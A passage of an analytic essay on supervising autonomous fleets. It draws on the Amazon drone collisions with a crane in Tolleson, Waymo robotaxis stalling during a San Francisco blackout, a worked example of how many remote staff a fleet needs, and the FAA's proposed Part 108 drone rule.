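| 09:58:08 | Contact with it ends about 49 metres beyond the crane |

Nobody was hurt, although the first drone's battery came out and caught fire. The crane had only paint marks.

Amazon had foreseen this kind of event, so its crews scanned for obstructions, normally twice a day, in the morning and around midday. The crane was already on site during the morning scan, but its boom was not up. The first collision happened almost three hours after that scan and about two hours before the next. With five hours between scans, a crane raised at a random moment goes unnoticed for two and a half hours on average. Hourly scans would reduce that to half an hour and would probably have caught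 this crane, but not one raised minutes before a flight.

It is less clear what the drones sensed. *Estimated Noise Levels for Amazon Prime Air MK30 Drone* (2025), published by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) a month earlier, describes the aircraft as having "detect and avoid" technology and being "designed to handle unexpected situations". However, the first drone's published track shows it holding its heading and height until the data ends. The second dropped more than 40 metres in its last four seconds, but it ended up on the far side of the crane, so it was probably falling after the impact. The NTSB's factual reports contain no sensor readings and no finding of probable cause, so they do not establish whether the sensors missed the boom, detected it too late, or detected it without the software responding.

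The height of the collisions is uncertain. The crane operator estimated that the boom reached about 60 metres and that the drones struck it at 46 to 50 metres, but the drones' data puts them at about 60 metres. Either way, the route left almost no room above the boom. Raising the route by ten metres would not have been a reliable fix, because this type of crane can reach more than 90 metres.

When an MK30 malfunctions, it switches to vertical flight and looks for a clear place to land, according to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*. But the drones in Tolleson had no known fault that would have triggered this fallback before they hit the crane.

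### Why the second drone took off

The second drone left more than seven minutes after the first one's data ended, much longer than the seconds available in the handover experiments. A person who knew about the first collision could have kept the second drone at the depot. The crane operator knew, and had stopped work to look at the damage when the second drone struck. But a crane operator would not normally have a way to reach the people who launch Amazon's drones.

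The NTSB's reports do not explain why Amazon let the second drone leave. Staff may not have noticed that the first was missing, or they may have assumed that it had a mechanical fault. The second drone switched on at 09:40 and started its flight checks a minute later, but it did not leave the depot until 09:56, and the reports give no reason for the delay.

A simple rule could have saved the second drone. As soon as one drone disappeared on a route, the software would hold every other drone assigned to that route until a person found out why. This would cause some unnecessary delays, since radio links fail for harmless reasons, but a late parcel is better than another collision. The rule would also work for obstacles nobody had imagined, because the software would only have to detect a missing drone.

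In *Amazon on the Lookout for Moving Obstacles After Delivery Drones Hit Crane*, Niles quotes an Amazon spokesperson as saying that an internal review found no "issue with the drones or the technology that supports them". The company still introduced "enhanced visual landscape inspections" to look for moving obstructions such as cranes, and planned to resume deliveries two days after the collisions. The statement includes no schedule for the inspections and no change to how the loss of one drone affects the next launch.

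The claim about the technology is true only if the drone was never meant to avoid cranes. In that case, the flights depended on people checking the route beforehand and finding every crane in time. Better inspections would help, but the drones would still depend just as much on the last one.

The NTSB made this a Class 3 investigation, a category meant to find underlying safety issues, according to Unmanned Airspace's *NTSB releases preliminary findings into Amazon drone collision with crane*. Overhead obstacles have remained a problem for Amazon. In November 2026, one of its drones hit a cable and crashed onto a garage in suburban Detroit (Betz, 2026, *Amazon delivery drone crashes onto garage after hitting cable*). Federal investigators are still looking into that crash, so it is too early to assume it had the same cause.

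### Taxis that stopped to ask

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. The outage disabled hundreds of traffic signals, according to eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of Waymo's cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

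The cars were programmed to treat a junction with dark signals as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But a car could also ask a person to confirm that its choice was safe. According to Waymo's account of the day, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), cars did this only occasionally, but with so many signals dark at once, there was a "concentrated spike" in requests. Staff fell behind, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion.

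Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks early on, out of caution, and says they had worked during smaller power cuts. It also says its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. This suggests the software could usually handle dark signals, but the account gives no figures for confirmation requests, staff or stopped cars, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from it.

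Lost radio links may have contributed to the problem. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also knocked out cellular networks, and warns about robotaxis losing contact with the people who help them. Waymo's explanation mentions the backlog but not lost connections. Both problems could have occurred together, since an event that triggers requests for help can also disrupt the connections needed to send them.

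Some taxis were also blocking others, according to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, so staff might have had to free particular cars before the rest could move. If ten cars are stopped nose to tail in one lane and staff answer their requests in the order they arrived, nine of the answers may be useless until the front car moves. Staff need to see the whole street, and a system that presents each car's request separately hides this.

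In the end, people at Waymo paused the service in the area, told the fleet to pull over and park, and brought the cars back to depots in waves. Afterwards, the company began giving all its cars information about regional power cuts so they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". It also promised to revise its emergency procedures and training for firefighters and police.

### How many people a fleet needs

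A simple calculation shows how a fleet can seem well staffed and still be overwhelmed. All the numbers in it are invented. If N machines each make r requests an hour, and each request takes a person m minutes, the average number of staff kept busy is:

> staff = N × r × m / 60

Take a fleet of 200 machines, one minute per request and five staff on duty:

| | Ordinary hour | Power cut |
|---|---|---|
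| Requests per machine per hour | 0.5 | 10 |
| Requests from the whole fleet | 100 | 2,000 |
| Staff kept busy | About 2 | About 33 |
| Requests that five staff can answer | 300 | 300 |
| Unanswered requests added each hour | None | 1,700 |

On an ordinary day, the five staff have three times the capacity they need, but they have none to spare once each machine makes 1.5 requests an hour. A manager judging by ordinary days might reasonably consider cutting a position.

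The backlog of 1,700 assumes that the taxis keep requesting help at the same rate. But a taxi waiting for an answer does not reach the next junction, so it sends no new requests. In a fleet of only 200, the queue therefore levels off, with most of the taxis stopped. Five people release 300 taxis an hour. If each runs for six minutes before it needs help again, only 30 are moving at any time. Another 5 are being helped, and 165 are waiting for about 33 minutes each. Starting from normal traffic, more than 150 of the 200 would be stopped within 15 minutes.

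By the same calculation, five staff could answer every request from a fleet of 30 cars, even during the power cut. This suggests why a cautious rule can work for years and then fail. The company can keep adding cars that follow the same rule, and nothing seems wrong until the next large outage, when staff receive more requests than they can answer.

Ordinary surprises are mostly independent. One taxi meets a fallen branch while another meets a badly parked van, and requests for help average out over a whole fleet. If 100 independent requests are expected in an hour, the number will exceed 130 in well under 1% of hours. A power cut makes every machine more likely to request help at the same time, so the requests don't average out and ordinary experience is a poor guide to how many will arrive.

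A whole drone fleet could face the same moral surprise at once. If one flight in 150 met a funeral procession, a fleet flying 200 village surveys would meet one or two on a normal day, and a single supervisor could think carefully about each. If a national leader had just died, most of the 200 drones might have mourners in the road below them. Each drone might correctly ask a person what to do, but most would get no answer in time. A taxi can wait at the kerb, but a small drone may not have enough battery to hover for 33 minutes, so it would usually have to follow its fallback.

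Hiring 33 people for a rare emergency would be expensive, and they would have almost nothing to do on other days. Letting one decision cover many machines would be better. Once someone confirms that the power is out across a district, the cars there do not need to send a request at every junction. Waymo's update seems to work on this principle. If it reduced the rate from 10 requests an hour to 1, the five staff in the example could cope, because only about three would be busy.

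A wrong decision would then also apply everywhere. In San Francisco, police officers directed traffic by hand at some junctions, where treating the dark signal as a four-way stop could be a mistake. A fleet therefore still needs individual requests for junctions that differ from the rest, and enough staff to answer them.

### Too little help and too much

The two fleets failed in nearly opposite ways. In Tolleson, nothing in the public record suggests that either drone detected a problem or requested help, so extra supervisors would have made no difference unless one of them was watching for missing drones. Many of Waymo's cars did detect that something was unusual, but there were too few people to answer their requests.

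Fixing one failure can therefore make the other worse. If Amazon's drones became much more sensitive to unfamiliar objects and asked a person about each one, they might detect more cranes but would also send many more requests. If Waymo's cars send fewer requests, the queue gets shorter, but a person is less likely to check the decision when a car misjudges a junction.

In both cities, the machines also needed information that somebody else already had. The crane operator knew there was a crane on the route, and the electricity company knew the power was out. Sending such information once to every machine it concerns takes less effort than having each machine detect the problem itself. It is also much safer when a machine would otherwise detect an obstacle only by hitting it.

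### What Part 108 would require

In August 2025, two months before the Tolleson collisions, the FAA proposed Part 108, a rule for routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight. Amazon was flying under an individual exemption. The new rule would replace much of this case-by-case permission with general requirements.

The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* describes two supervisory jobs. An operations supervisor would be responsible for the safety of the whole operation, while flight coordinators would oversee the aircraft directly and "intervene to ensure safe conditions, if necessary". Neither would need a pilot's certificate, although Pilot Institute notes that a coordinator would need five hours' experience with the particular model of drone.

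Under the proposal, coordinators would give high-level commands through an automated system instead of flying the drone themselves, and many operators objected that this rules out traditional control by a pilot (DLA Piper, 2025). The FAA argues that the industry has come to rely on technology "rather than human interaction or intervention" (quoted in DroneXL, 2025). A command to wait or turn back is probably enough for most surprises. In Tolleson, such a command would have been enough to keep the second drone at the depot.

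Operators would have to ensure adequate radio coverage and have procedures for a lost link, though the FAA's summary does not specify a response such as landing or returning. They would also have to identify hazards along the route and reduce the risk from them. The drones would have to automatically avoid "other cooperating aircraft", which means aircraft that broadcast their position. A crane does not broadcast its position, so this requirement would not have prevented the collisions. The duty to identify hazards might have, depending on how often the FAA expected operators to check for them.

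The proposal would also ban flights over large open-air gatherings such as concerts and crowded parks. Forty mourners on a village road probably would not count. Like the fallbacks in an ordinary autopilot, the ban is mainly meant to protect people from physical harm.

There would be no single limit on the number of drones per coordinator. According to Pilot Institute, each manufacturer's manual would set a ratio for its aircraft, and the FAA says it would evaluate case by case any proposal to fly several drones at once. A company could have up to 25 active survey drones, or 100 delivery drones, on a basic permit and would need a fuller certificate for more. At the invented rates above, 25 survey drones would give a coordinator about 13 minutes of work in an ordinary hour, but would keep more than four coordinators busy during a shared surprise. A fleet of 100 delivery drones would need less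 than one coordinator's time in an ordinary hour and about 17 coordinators during a shared surprise.

A ratio tested only on ordinary days would therefore be unsafe. The FAA could use its case-by-case reviews to require each operator to show what its fleet does when every drone requests help at once, and when none can reach anyone. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) quotes Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous technology at Carnegie Mellon University, making a similar argument about driverless cars. He says that after a failure in a blackout, regulators should require proof that the cars could handle an earthquake.

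Part 108 is not yet in force. The FAA missed Congress's deadline of 7 December 2026 for issuing the final rule, as Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. On 8 December, the rule was still with the White House office that reviews federal regulations, where it had been since 10 July. The drone industry wants it published at once. The pilots' association AOPA wants the FAA to put out a further proposal first, mainly because the August 2025 version would give drones priority over some crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position. The FAA reopened public comments on that question in January. According to Ryan, Congress's audit office later reported gaps in the agency's planning for collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft. The final text may therefore differ from the proposal.
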